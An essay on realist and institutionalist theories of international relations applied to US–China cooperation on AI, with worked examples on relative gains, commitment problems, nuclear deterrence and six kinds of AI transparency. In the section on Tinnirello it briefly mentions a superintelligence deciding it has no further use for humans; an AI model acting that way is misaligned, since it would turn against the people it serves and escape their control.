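# Realist doubts about great-power cooperation on AI, and the case for pushing transparency anyway

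## What realism says about states, and what cooperation on AI would involve

Realism is a family of theories about international relations. Realists see states as the main actors in world politics and expect them to compete for power and security because no government stands above them to keep the peace. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations*, realism goes back to Thucydides, the Greek historian who attributed the war between Athens and Sparta to the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta.

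The same reasoning now applies to artificial intelligence (AI). AI is at the centre of the rivalry between the United States and China, as Marijan (2025) points out in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, and most states hesitate to back binding rules on its military use or even to share information about it. In June 2026, the historian Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the two countries. About three months later, their governments announced a dialogue on the subject.

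Many realists hold that the United States and China, each responsible for its own survival, will not accept large-scale cooperation on AI. The counterargument grants much of this but holds that governments, companies and researchers should still push for maximal transparency about AI research, because the possible losses are so large. Both claims contain a vague term. "Large-scale" could cover anything from a telephone line to a shared laboratory, and "maximal" could mean full disclosure or only as much as is prudent.

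### The premises realists share

Realists use "anarchy" to mean what a study guide from Oxford University Press defines as the absence of any central authority that can make states follow rules. This does not imply chaos, since states under anarchy still trade, exchange ambassadors and sign treaties. But if one state breaks a treaty on AI, the injured party has no police to call and no court that can compel the offender to stop. Each state therefore has to look after itself, which realists call self-help.

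Uncertainty about intentions makes self-help urgent for states. A government can count a rival's missiles or data centres, but it cannot observe what the rival's leaders mean to do with them, let alone what their successors will want. It also cannot assume that the rival's equipment is only defensive, since almost anything can do harm. The American political scientist John Mearsheimer, quoted in reading notes from MIT, said that "for every neck, there are two hands to choke it." Many AI tools can be used for both defence and attack. For example, a program that finds flaws in software helps a state repair its own networks and break into someone else's.

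Realists also assume that states act rationally and put survival first, because a state that has lost its independence can pursue no other aim. On this view, each state builds up its own strength because others can harm it, it can't be sure that they won't, and no one will rescue it if they do. Its neighbours reason in the same way. The result is a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to protect itself make another less secure and provoke a response. Burton, in *Theories of AI and the Necessity of Moving Between Disciplines*, sees no reason to discard the idea for AI, and notes that many observers already see arms-race dynamics in its military uses.

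Nothing in these premises settles how much strength is enough. Realists disagree about that, and the disagreement matters a good deal for AI.

### Classical, defensive and offensive realism

Classical realists trace conflict to human nature. Hans Morgenthau, whose *Politics among Nations* (1948) became the standard textbook, wrote of an *animus dominandi*, a desire to dominate, and held that statesmen "think and act in terms of interest defined as power." But he also valued prudence, the weighing of likely consequences, and advised states to avoid moral crusades and seek compromises that served both sides' interests. The French scholar Raymond Aron objected that if the foreign policies of Napoleon, Stalin and Louis XVI all come down to a struggle for power, the theory is hard to dispute but we learn very little from it. On Morgenthau's account, cooperation on AI would depend a good deal on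 the judgment of particular leaders.

Defensive realists start from the structure of the international system. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz compared states to firms in a market, which must stay in business whatever their owners believe and so come to behave alike. In his theory, anarchy stays constant while the distribution of power among states varies. States want security, and power is a means to it. Beyond a certain point, more power adds less and less security because other states combine against any state that grows too strong, so restraint often serves a state better than expansion. But Waltz named two obstacles to cooperation, insecurity and the fear that a partner will gain more from a deal. He also said, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that his theory could not explain the foreign policies of particular states. Using it to predict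 that Washington and Beijing will reject a given AI agreement therefore goes beyond what he claimed for it.

Offensive realists accept nearly the same premises and draw a harsher conclusion. Mearsheimer set out the theory in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), arguing that because no state can tell how much power will keep it safe, each does best to gather as much as it can. He considered hegemony, or being the only great power in the system, the safest position. The encyclopedia article *Offensive realism* quotes him: "Only a misguided state would pass up an opportunity to be the hegemon." Oceans and the threat of retaliation prevent any state from dominating the whole world, so in practice great powers aim to dominate their own region. Mearsheimer has also long argued that international institutions do little to restrain great powers. He has not softened his position. India's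 World's *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, a summary of his 2026 article of that name, quotes him as writing that "States in anarchy have no choice but to compete."

The National Interest's *The Best Defense*, a review of Mearsheimer's book, describes the dispute in terms from economics. Defensive realists think states "satisfice", or stop when they have enough, while offensive realists think states maximize. Both camps reason from anarchy, so anarchy alone doesn't imply that rivals will refuse limits on AI. A realist who predicts they will refuse must also assume something about how much a lead in AI would be worth and how safe a state could feel without one.

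### The institutionalist alternative

Liberal institutionalists, the realists' main opponents, agree that states pursue their own interests and that no world government exists, but they expect international institutions to make cooperation possible anyway. *After Hegemony* (Keohane 1984), the best-known statement of this view, distinguishes cooperation from harmony. In harmony, each party's selfish policy happens to suit the others, so nobody has to change anything. Cooperation happens when policies would otherwise clash and governments adjust them to one another's preferences, often under threats as well as promises. If they see each other's policies as obstacles and don't try to adjust, the result is discord. The rivalry between the United States and China is therefore no evidence against cooperation, which by this definition arises only where there is actual or potential conflict.

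Keohane uses a theorem of the economist Ronald Coase to explain why states can fail to strike bargains that would benefit them both. In one example, soot from a paint factory dirties the washing that a nearby laundry hangs outdoors. Moving the drying indoors would cost the laundry $20,000, and cleaning up the emissions would cost the factory $10,000. Even if the law lets the factory pollute, the laundry can pay it between $10,000 and $20,000 to stop, and both come out ahead. Coase's result requires a legal framework that settles who is liable, perfect information, and negotiations that cost nothing. World politics meets none of these conditions, so states can miss a good bargain even when their interests are compatible.

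Keohane's remedy is the international regime, a set of principles, norms, rules and procedures around which governments' expectations converge in some area. Regimes change the consequences of keeping or breaking a promise, though they cannot enforce agreements as a state enforces contracts. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the postwar trade regime, a discriminatory trade measure counted as a violation that affected many other dealings, and the rules justified retaliation. Regimes also spread information, which is their most important function on a market-failure view like Keohane's. A government that suspects its partner has better information will turn down even a fair deal, much as a buyer who cannot judge a used car walks away from a sound one. Two governments that would both gain from slower AI development could fail to agree only because neither knows how far the other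 has got.

The argument is somewhat harder to apply to AI. Keohane drew his cases from the world economy, where a cheated state usually loses income, but it might lose much more if cheated over a decisive military technology. He also held that regimes are easier to maintain than to create, and that American dominance helped to create the ones he studied. AI does not yet have much of a regime to maintain. In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) counted 166 regulatory initiatives by international organisations between 2015 and 2021, against 154 by national authorities, but found that no institution had become the core global regulator.

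### What cooperation on AI could ask of a state

What a state gives up, and how badly it would suffer if its partner cheated, is a better measure of how much an agreement demands than the agreement's legal force. Lawyers often sort agreements by legal force, from "soft law" such as guidelines and declarations to "hard law" such as treaties. But a government gives up almost nothing under a binding treaty to answer the telephone, while it would give up a great deal by keeping an informal promise to stop building powerful AI systems.

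An incident hotline requires the least cooperation. Two governments agree on whom to call when an AI system malfunctions, or when one government could mistake an AI system's attack for a deliberate act by the other. Each government decides during the incident what to disclose, and neither gives up any system or plan.

Shared safety research requires somewhat more of states. Scientists from both countries exchange methods for keeping AI systems under human control and detecting dangerous behaviour, but these methods can have other uses. A technique that makes a system follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, including to an army. A state that shares such methods may give away part of an advantage, though it remains free to build what it likes.

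Common testing standards commit governments to the same tests for advanced AI systems, such as a test of whether a system would help someone make a biological weapon. In a weaker form, each country runs the tests at home and keeps the results to itself. A stronger form would bar any system that fails from both countries' markets. States might want the stronger form because, as Tallberg and colleagues argue, a country with looser rules may gain a competitive edge, which tempts others to loosen theirs. Common rules could then benefit everyone.

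Verified limits on training go much further. Training is the process of producing an AI model from data, and for the largest models it takes many specialised chips. Two states could cap the computing power any developer may use, or forbid certain kinds of system, and then check compliance by inspection or technical means. Each state would give up something it was able to build, and would have to trust the checks, because a rival that secretly trained a forbidden model might pull ahead of a state that complied.

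A joint project would be the most ambitious form of cooperation. The two countries would pool chips and researchers, build the most advanced systems together, and either close their national programmes or put them under the joint project. They would have to agree on who controls the finished system, and each would depend on its rival for a technology that both regard as vital. If the national programmes continued at full speed, the project would amount to shared research with a larger budget.

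In the realist claim, "large-scale" cooperation means agreements under which a state forgoes capabilities it could have built and would be seriously exposed if its partner cheated. Verified training limits and a true joint project qualify, but hotlines and shared safety research do not. Testing standards qualify only when failing a test blocks a system on both sides. Most international activity on AI in the early 2020s fell well short of this. The principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development agreed in 2019 and the ethics recommendation that UNESCO adopted in 2021 do not oblige any state to hold back a system. A realist can accept such texts, or a working hotline, without giving up the claim. Even Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher whose picture of life without government many realists apply to states, allowed that sovereigns could make treaties.

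### Six things that people call transparency

Writers use "transparency" in different senses. Marijan finds that armed forces often use it to mean that their own operators understand how a system works, which she calls internal transparency. External transparency means openness to outsiders, whether allies, rivals or the public, and is the kind at issue between the United States and China. It covers at least six practices, which differ in what outsiders receive and what a rival could do with it.

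| Practice | What outsiders receive | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing research | Methods and findings, in papers or code | Build on them |
| Releasing model weights | The numbers that make up a trained model, with which anyone who has suitable computers can run and alter it | Use the model without paying to train it |
| Disclosing capabilities | What a system can do, and how well | Work out whether it is ahead or behind |
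| Disclosing safety methods and test results | How developers try to control a system, and where they failed | Copy the safeguards, or look for ways around them |
| Reporting incidents | Accidents, misuse and losses of control | Avoid the same mistake, or exploit the weakness |
| Opening facilities to inspection | Whether a laboratory or data centre complies with an agreement | Observe equipment and methods that the agreement does not cover |

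A company or government can adopt one of these practices without the others. A company can release a model's weights without disclosing its safety tests, or report every accident without publishing any research. Some practices are also harder to reverse than others. A government can stop publishing or send inspectors home, but nobody can recall a model's weights once people have copied them.

Nuclear weapons provide a precedent for partial disclosure. Marijan notes that some nuclear states have disclosed how many delivery systems they hold and roughly how many warheads. Such figures can build confidence without revealing how the weapons are designed. She expects many military uses of AI to stay secret, and warns that too much openness about how a system works could show an attacker how to corrupt its data. For the applications that matter most to global security, she aims for "translucency",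 meaning partial transparency.

"Maximal transparency" can therefore mean two things. If it means taking all six practices as far as possible, one dangerous practice is enough to make the proposal unacceptable, and releasing weights is an obvious candidate. If it means as much openness as is safe, hardly anyone will object, but there is no concrete recommendation until someone specifies which disclosures are safe, and for whom. Each practice has to be judged separately, because the arguments about releasing weights don't settle whether to report incidents, or vice versa.

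Of these practices, only inspecting a rival's data centres depends on the cooperation that realists doubt, because it requires the rival's consent and usually an agreement for the inspectors to check. A state or a company can do the other five now, without waiting for others. It may even do so for selfish reasons. Marijan cites the political scientist James Marquardt, who argues that powerful countries such as the United States adopt transparency in military affairs for their own strategic purposes.

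## Why rivals seek power and guard against unequal gains

Realists can easily explain why a government might publish AI research for its own strategic purposes, but they doubt it would hold back capabilities under an agreement with a rival. Two of their reasons concern power directly. Offensive realists expect a great power to keep building its capabilities as long as it can gain a larger lead. Many realists of other schools argue that a state will reject an agreement that benefits it if its rival would benefit more, which political scientists call the problem of relative gains.

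### From five assumptions to hegemony

Mearsheimer derives his theory from five assumptions, which Slenzok (2025), in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?*, sets out before criticising them:

1. No government stands above states.
2. Every great power has some ability to attack the others.
3. No state can be sure what the others intend.
4. Each state's main goal is survival, meaning control of its territory and of its own political order.
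5. Great powers are rational. They consider how others will respond, and they look at long-term consequences as well as immediate ones.

Together, these assumptions give states a reason to fear each other, without implying that any state wants to attack. Country B may be friendly to country A today, but B's government may change its mind or lose office while its weapons remain. Since A puts survival first, this fear outweighs its other concerns, and since A is rational, it will act on that fear.

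A then has to decide how much power it needs. Waltz thought that a rough balance was usually enough. Mearsheimer disagrees, because some states may have aggressive plans, A cannot tell which ones, and a balance that holds now may not hold in ten years. The wider A's margin over B, the safer A is, so by his reasoning A should keep seeking power until no other state could threaten it, which is hegemony. In practice a great power can dominate only its own region, so it also tries to keep others from dominating theirs, since a second regional hegemon would be free to interfere abroad. On this account China should try to dominate Asia and the United States should try to prevent it, even if both governments only want to be safe, which is the tragedy Mearsheimer's title refers to.

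### Tinnirello's application to AI

Tinnirello, in *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system* (2018), applied the theory to AI. He begins with hopes for the technology, such as cures for terminal diseases and an end to war and inequality. Some expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, to be the last invention anyone needs to make. Tinnirello then warns that a superintelligence might decide it has no further use for humans, and that AI will very likely have a role in war. He also cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle that developers should build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals.

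Under anarchy, nobody can hold states to such a principle. Pavuna (2019) reviews *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security*, the volume that contains the chapter. In Pavuna's summary, Tinnirello concludes that the greatest danger comes from regional powers that develop military AI despite conventions and experts' appeals, because the security dilemma draws them into an arms spiral. Pavuna contrasts this with a chapter by Phil Torres, who worries more about malicious individuals.

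Mearsheimer's assumptions lead to that conclusion. AI increases the harm states can do to each other and makes their intentions harder to judge, because the same chips can train a model for hospitals or one for missile targeting, and outsiders cannot easily tell which. A state that puts survival first will not let a rival be the only one with military AI, so it builds its own, which gives the rival a reason to speed up.

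Superintelligence would change the theory as well as raise the stakes. In Mearsheimer's account, great powers can dominate only their own regions because oceans make it hard to move armies. A state with an AI system that could disable an enemy's networks, or locate all its nuclear forces, would not need to send an army. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower its rivals despite their nuclear deterrents, global hegemony would become possible. An offensive realist who believes this has to expect great powers to pursue hegemony, if only to keep others from achieving it first.

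Much of this reasoning would apply to any very destructive weapon, which makes it a weak basis for predicting what states will do about AI in particular. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same anarchy and uncertainty in 1972, when they agreed to limit missile defences and signed a convention banning biological weapons. An offensive realist could answer that the Soviet Union then ran a large secret biological weapons programme. Still, the two treaties fared differently under the same anarchy, so predictions about AI have to draw on the features of the technology and how easily a state could cheat.

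A race also does not necessarily end in war. *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, a forum post, describes two imaginary countries, the Hegemon and the Challenger, that both try to maximise their relative power in Mearsheimer's sense. Both are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The author nevertheless concludes that AGI that did what its builders wanted would not greatly increase the probability of conflict.

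### How much security is worth

Slenzok accepts that the world is anarchic and that great powers can hurt each other. He disputes Mearsheimer's treatment of uncertainty, survival and rationality, mostly with arguments from economics. His first objection, though, is a logical one, that trying to become a hegemon may be unsafe even if being one is very safe. Mearsheimer discusses five bids for hegemony. Napoleonic France, Germany under Wilhelm II, Germany under Hitler and imperial Japan all failed, usually with ruinous results for themselves. Only the United States succeeded, and its neighbours were exceptionally weak. A state that cared most about survival would consider this record before making its own bid.

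Slenzok distinguishes between being unsure and knowing nothing. Investors are never sure about future prices, but they often profit from informed guesses. Canadians can't prove that the United States won't invade, but they have good grounds for thinking it won't. Mearsheimer also assumes that rational states consider each other's preferences, which they couldn't do if those preferences were unknowable. If states can learn about each other's preferences, a peaceful state has some chance of showing that it is peaceful. To reach his conclusion, Mearsheimer has to add that states must assume the worst about their rivals, which the political scientist Shiping Tang calls a hidden sixth assumption.

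States would assume the worst only if they cared about security far more than about anything else. In *Mearsheimer's World*, a review of the 2001 book, Snyder praised the book as "a major theoretical advance". But in a passage that Slenzok quotes, he traced the aggressiveness of its states to an unstated assumption that great powers value security very highly, much more than Waltz's states do. Slenzok applies to security the economists' expectation that each additional unit of a good is worth less than the one before. He suggests that a country as secure as Turkey may reasonably prefer schools or consumer goods to more military power, even though it is nowhere near hegemony.

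This is a good objection to the general theory, but it may not apply to AI. Each additional tank adds a little less to a country's safety, whereas the final advance that gives a country a decisive lead in AI could be worth more than all the earlier ones. *The Great AI Game*, published by the Austrian international affairs institute oiip, describes the competition between the United States and China as "genuinely first-past-the-post." In a collection on AGI and stability edited by Hal Brands, Mark Leonard predicts instead that "AI will get commodified, erasing any first-mover advantage" (quoted by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo). If Leonard is right, a six-month lead is worth little once the rival catches up, and Slenzok's point about diminishing returns applies to AI as well.

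Slenzok's other economic objection is to the comparison between states and firms, which realists took from Waltz. In a market with thousands of sellers, a firm that ignores the going price fails. Great powers are few, so they are more like firms in an oligopoly, a market with a handful of large firms. Jonathan Kirshner, a classical realist whom Slenzok follows here, points out that such firms have considerable freedom in choosing a strategy. Knowing that a market has two dominant firms is not enough to predict whether they will fight for market share or quietly avoid a price war, and the same applies to predicting how two leading AI powers will behave.

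### Institutions as a reflection of power

Mearsheimer's theory leaves little role for Keohane's regimes. In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, published in the winter of 1994–95, he argued that institutions reflect the distribution of power and have no independent effect on how states behave. In his view, great powers create them to keep or increase their share of power. For example, he credited the balance of power between the United States and the Soviet Union with keeping the peace in Europe during the Cold War, though many people credited NATO. He saw NATO, an American-led military alliance, as one of the tools the United States used to maintain its side of that balance.

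He accepted that states cooperate, but thought that fear of cheating and concern about relative gains held them back. He complained that liberal institutionalists had concentrated on cheating. Even if inspectors could prove that China was keeping its side of an AI agreement, Washington might still refuse to sign if it expected the agreement to leave China stronger.

The nuclear non-proliferation treaty of 1968 fits Mearsheimer's account fairly well. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a device before 1967, so its rules favour the states that were already strong. An AI treaty written by Washington and Beijing might protect their lead over everyone else in the same way. Offensive realists could easily explain such a treaty, but they would be surprised by one that stopped either country from overtaking the other.

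Robert Keohane and Lisa Martin replied in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (1995) by asking why governments invested so much in institutions if institutions made no difference. They also argued that institutions can ease concern about relative gains by providing better information about what each side is getting, which makes it easier to share the benefits evenly.

Slenzok also objects that Mearsheimer is inconsistent about how far ahead states look. He quotes Mearsheimer's 1995 claim that institutions cannot stop states from behaving as "short-term power maximizers," but Mearsheimer also assumes that states plan for the long term and that great powers prepare for threats that may be decades away. A government that prepares for conflict decades ahead should also count the benefits of decades of cooperation. Game theorists have found that repeated dealings favour cooperation because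 each side can punish cheating in the next round. Mearsheimer's best defence is that a state has to survive the first betrayal in order to punish it. States nearly always survive being cheated in trade, but a state might not survive a rival overpowering it with superintelligence.

### Grieco's formula

Joseph Grieco put the concern about relative gains into a formula in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988):

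U = V − k(W − V)

Here U is what an agreement is worth to a state, V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is the state's sensitivity to the gap between them. A state with a k of zero cares only about its own gain. Grieco thought k was always above zero under anarchy, but varied. It is higher towards an adversary than towards an old ally, and in military matters than in economic ones. It also rises when a state is losing ground, or when its partner could easily turn the gains into power. Most of these conditions give the United States and China reason to set k high for AI.

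Suppose a joint AI project would give country A 4 units of benefit and country B 10, and that without it both get nothing. If A subtracts k units for each unit by which B's gain exceeds its own, the project is worth 4 − k(10 − 4), or 4 − 6k, to A. That value is zero when k is 2/3, and A refuses the project if k is higher.

| Sensitivity to gaps (k) | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 |
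| 1/2 | 1 | 13 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 14 |
| 1 | −2 | 16 |

When k is 1, A rejects a project that would have left it 4 units better off, and B misses out on a gain of 10. A refuses because it is unwilling to let B pull ahead, even though no one has cheated or misunderstood anything. B values the project more as k rises, because the formula counts A's falling behind as a benefit to B.

B could save the project by sharing its gains. If it gave A 3 units, each would end up with 7, and A would accept no matter how large its k. A smaller payment may be enough: if k is 1, A comes out ahead once it receives more than two-thirds of a unit. Relative gains therefore block an agreement only when the parties can't divide the benefits more evenly. They can divide money or computing time in a shared data centre, but knowledge is much harder to divide because B cannot hand back part of what its engineers have learned.

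Slenzok complains that realists seldom specify how much more relative gains matter than absolute ones. A secure country with serious economic or environmental problems might gain more from cooperation than from protecting its margin over a rival. Its k, the sensitivity to relative gains in Grieco's formula, might then be quite small. The formula doesn't give a value for k, and an analyst who infers a high k from a state's refusal to cooperate and then uses it to explain that refusal is arguing in a circle.

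### Sharing safety research

The same arithmetic applies to safety methods that also improve capabilities. Suppose A has found a better way to make AI systems follow instructions and is considering sharing it with B. Fewer accidents are worth 4 units to each country. But B has more chips and can also use the method to build better military systems, which is worth another 6 units. The gains are again 4 and 10, so A keeps the method to itself if its k exceeds 2/3.

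If the method only prevented accidents, each country would gain 4, so there would be no gap and A would share it at any k. A list of accidents and their causes is probably closer to this case than a new training technique. Realists who worry about relative gains therefore have less reason to object to incident reports than to joint work on training methods.

In practice, A would not know the true figures. Suppose it thinks there is a probability p that B can turn the method to military use and gain 10, and that B will otherwise gain 4. The expected value to A is then 4 − 6kp. If k is 2, A refuses when p is above one in three. B may suspect the same of A. If each government thinks the other would make better use of shared research, both will hold back even when they would gain equally.

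The size of the common danger matters too. A refuses when k exceeds its own gain divided by the gap. If avoiding a loss of control were worth 40 units to each country instead of 4, and B still gained 6 more from military use, A would refuse only if k were above about 6.7. Even governments that watch each other's gains closely could therefore share safety research if their leaders believed the danger was that large.

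### Two powers or many

Duncan Snidal argued in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that concern about unequal gains quickly becomes less of an obstacle to cooperation as the number of states grows. If there are only two states and each cares only about the gap between them, no agreement can benefit both. With more states, any two that cooperate can both gain on those that stay out. A state that refuses every unequal agreement then risks falling behind the ones that accept them.

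The joint project can illustrate a simplified version of the argument. Suppose a third country, C, takes no part and gains nothing, and A compares its own gain with the average gain of the other two. That average is 5, only one more than A's gain, so A now refuses only if its k exceeds 4. If a second outsider, D, also gains nothing, the average falls to about 3.3. This is less than A's gain, so A accepts the project whatever its k.

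This assumes that A worries about all its rivals equally. If B accounts for nine-tenths of A's concern and C for one-tenth, A refuses once its k exceeds 0.8, a threshold only slightly higher than in the original example. The United States and China look closer to this case. oiip finds that no other state can realistically secure independent access to every layer of the AI industry, however much it spends, so each of the two has one rival that matters far more than the rest. Snidal's reply is therefore only a limited answer to the worry about unequal gains in their main AI programmes. It would be a stronger answer if AI became a commodity, as Leonard expects, because many countries would then be serious competitors.

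Snidal's reasoning does apply where the two powers share an interest against outsiders. Both would prefer that terrorists not get AI tools for making biological weapons, and neither loses ground to the other by keeping such tools from spreading. Such agreements should be easier to reach than limits on the two countries' own AI training, but they fall short of large-scale cooperation because neither side gives up anything it wants to build.

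### Whether anyone could use force

In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), Robert Powell argued that a state's concern about a partner's larger gains depends on whether the partner could benefit from using force. The states in his model care only about their own welfare, but a partner that gains more now may use its advantage to attack later. If the losses from war are small enough for such an attack to benefit the attacker, the states cannot cooperate on terms that leave one of them ahead. They can cooperate on those terms when war would be too destructive for either state to exploit an advantage by attacking.

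The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and a major war between them would be ruinous whoever had the better AI. They should therefore be able to tolerate unequal gains from most uses of AI, such as medicine or translation. This would change if AI made force usable again, for example by finding missile submarines reliably enough for a disarming first strike, or by crippling a country's power grid without provoking nuclear retaliation. The dispute over relative gains in AI is therefore largely about whether AI can undermine deterrence.

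PRIO quotes Brands as writing that "the bedrock of stability in the AGI era is US advantage." By Powell's reasoning, China could not accept an agreement that gave the United States a lead large enough to make force usable. In the same collection, Jacquelyn Schneider reviews experiments and wargames, including her own, and finds fear much less likely than anger or overconfidence to cause a pre-emptive attack. Her evidence concerns decisions to strike first, so it does not rule out fear as a motive for building weapons. But it suggests that a wide lead could be dangerous because of the confidence it gives the leading country.

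### Who decides for the state

The calculations so far treat a state as a single person with a single k. Slenzok considers this a basic mistake. He argues that foreign policy results from bargaining among politicians, officials and organised interests, who often have aims other than the nation's survival. One vote changes almost nothing, so most citizens don't study foreign policy, and well-organised groups have more influence over it than the public does. The people who start wars rarely suffer the consequences, and the main threat to most leaders' positions comes from rivals at home. Slenzok also notes that Mearsheimer himself, in a book with Stephen Walt, explained American support for Israel by the influence of a lobby rather than by the country's security needs.

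In later work with Sebastian Rosato, Mearsheimer answered that people are social animals who need their nation to survive, and that political entities "exist in order to exist." Slenzok replies that if national loyalty were so strong, governments would not need conscription or high pay to raise armies. This reply is weaker than the rest of his case, because people can care a great deal about their country's survival and still hope that someone else will do the fighting, a problem Slenzok himself describes.

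Slenzok's view makes American and Chinese decisions on AI harder to predict, but not necessarily more cooperative. A developer that wants lighter regulation benefits from warning about China, while a chipmaker that wants Chinese customers benefits from playing down the rivalry. Either might get its way regardless of the effect on national security. Slenzok acknowledges that some of his economic premises are contestable and that a state behaves more like a single actor when its existence is in danger. He doubts offensive realism partly because the United States, Russia and China are so secure. If their leaders came to see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to national survival, they would be in the situation the realist model describes best.

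## Why a coming shift in power makes promises unreliable

A state that expects a rival to overtake it cannot rely on the rival's promises, even if it knows exactly what the rival wants. The rival may offer good terms today and intend to keep them, but once it is stronger it can demand more, and no authority above states can hold it to the old terms. Political scientists call this the commitment problem. If AI could make one state much stronger within a few years, the other would have a reason to attack before that happens and would find the rising state's assurances hard to believe.

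The American political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), asked why states fight when war destroys part of what they are fighting over and some settlement should therefore leave both sides better off. One of his answers is that states keep secrets about their strength. Before their 1904 war with Japan, Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side even odds if it attacked at once. Japan knew more about both armies, but it could not prove its strength without revealing how it planned to win.

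Fearon's other answer is the commitment problem. He shows that states may be unable to settle even when their motives are known and fixed, whereas the usual account of the security dilemma rests on uncertainty about motives. He compares the states to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise to leave him alone. Repeated dealings don't help, because whoever is killed cannot retaliate later.

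In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) traced several kinds of commitment problem to one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. He also pointed out that better information doesn't always prevent war. In the 1930s Britain was unsure how much Hitler wanted and made a series of concessions to find out. It became more willing to fight as it grew surer that it could not satisfy him. Openness about AI might therefore clear up misunderstandings between Washington and Beijing without solving the commitment problem.

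### A worked example

Suppose a declining state, D, and a rising state, R, dispute a good worth 1 in each period. Both value a benefit next period at 0.9 times the same benefit now, so holding the good forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. A war would permanently settle who holds it. D has a 0.5 chance of winning if it fights now, but only a 0.1 chance from the next period on.

If war reduces D's payoff by c, attacking now is worth 0.5 × 10 − c, or 5 − c. If D waits, the most R can give it this period is the whole good, worth 1. R can also promise a share of later periods, but nothing can force it to keep that promise. By then war would be worth only 0.1 × 10 − c, or 1 − c, to D, and R has no reason to offer more. If c is above 1, D would rather accept nothing than fight, so R can keep everything. Waiting is then worth at most 1, and D does better to attack whenever 5 − c is more than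 1, that is, whenever c is less than 4.

| Cost of war to D | Value to D of attacking now | Value to D of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.45 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | −5 | 1 |

If war costs D 2, both states would prefer a deal that gives D benefits worth 3 and leaves R with 7, since war would give R only 5 minus its own costs. But R can deliver only 1 of those 3 now, and D has no reason to expect the other 2 later. Powell says the temporarily strong side uses its power to lock in a better outcome "while it still has the chance."

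The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose again that war reduces D's payoff by 2, but that D's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in eight steps of 0.05. Attacking at the start is still worth 3. But next period D will still be strong enough to insist on benefits worth 2.5, which are worth 2.25 today. R can therefore make waiting just as attractive by giving D only 0.75 of the good this period, and it can make similar concessions at every later step. A decline that leads to war when it happens all at once leads instead to a series of bargains when it happens slowly. Forecasts of how quickly AI will improve therefore help determine whether a declining state has a reason to attack.

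An advantage in striking first can make peace unstable even without a long-term decline. In Fearon's formula, no peaceful division is stable if striking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. Suppose the disputed good is worth 1, whoever attacks first wins with a probability of 0.7, and war costs each side 0.15. Each state then needs at least 0.55 of the good to accept peace, but those shares add up to 1.1. A cyberattack that worked only if it came before the other side's could have this effect.

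Powell also argues that the cost of deterrence can lead to war. A state that must spend 0.4 in every period to deter a rival faces a total cost of 4 at the same discount factor. If it expects that removing the threat by force would cost 3, it may prefer to fight. An AI race that looked endless and kept getting more expensive could likewise tempt a government to use force.

### What nuclear retaliation changes

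Nuclear weapons weaken D's case for attacking in two ways. First, D may lose far more in a war. Suppose D would lose 2 in conventional fighting and another 100 if R retaliated with nuclear weapons. D's expected loss passes 4 once it believes the chance of retaliation is above 2 per cent, so it doesn't have to think retaliation is likely.

Nuclear weapons also protect D after it has fallen behind. If R cannot push a nuclear-armed D too far, D will keep some share of the good in later periods, whatever the balance of conventional forces. A quarter of the good from next period onwards is worth 2.25 today. With the whole good now, waiting is worth 3.25, more than the 3 that D could get from a conventional war costing 2.

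A decisive advantage in AI would remove the second protection but leave the first danger in place. R could still hit D with missiles, and D's own missiles might soon be useless. D would have to choose between risking nuclear war now and depending on R's goodwill later, possibly with D's independence at stake. The main factual dispute is whether AI could put a state in that position.

### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

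Fearon took up this dispute thirty years after his article, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), and concluded that AI is unlikely to overturn nuclear deterrence. His example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. The vast American lead in warheads, tanks and wealth has not changed that, and he sees no reason why more wealth produced by AI would. In his comparison, nuclear weapons turn a conflict between great powers from a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, into an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. How much a state cares about the outcome then matters at least as much as its strength.

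To escape this condition, a state would need either a first strike that disarmed its enemy or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons stores at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the operation under real conditions, so even a very capable AI system could not reliably estimate the chance of success. An attacker with an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 50 hidden launchers would destroy all 50 only about 60 per cent of the time. Its odds would be much better if one attack on a shared command network could disable every launcher at once.

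In his chapter, Fearon also suggests that states could protect command systems by cutting them off from outside networks and sending orders with codes that only the sender and receiver hold on paper. States could also add decoys or choose their plans by tossing a coin, since intelligence alone can't predict the result. One of Fearon's colleagues suggested that Russia could move missile submarines into Lake Baikal if the oceans became transparent. Missile defence is harder still, because weapons can change course in flight or arrive by another route. Smugglers bring large quantities of drugs into well-guarded countries, and a desperate state could try the same with small nuclear devices.

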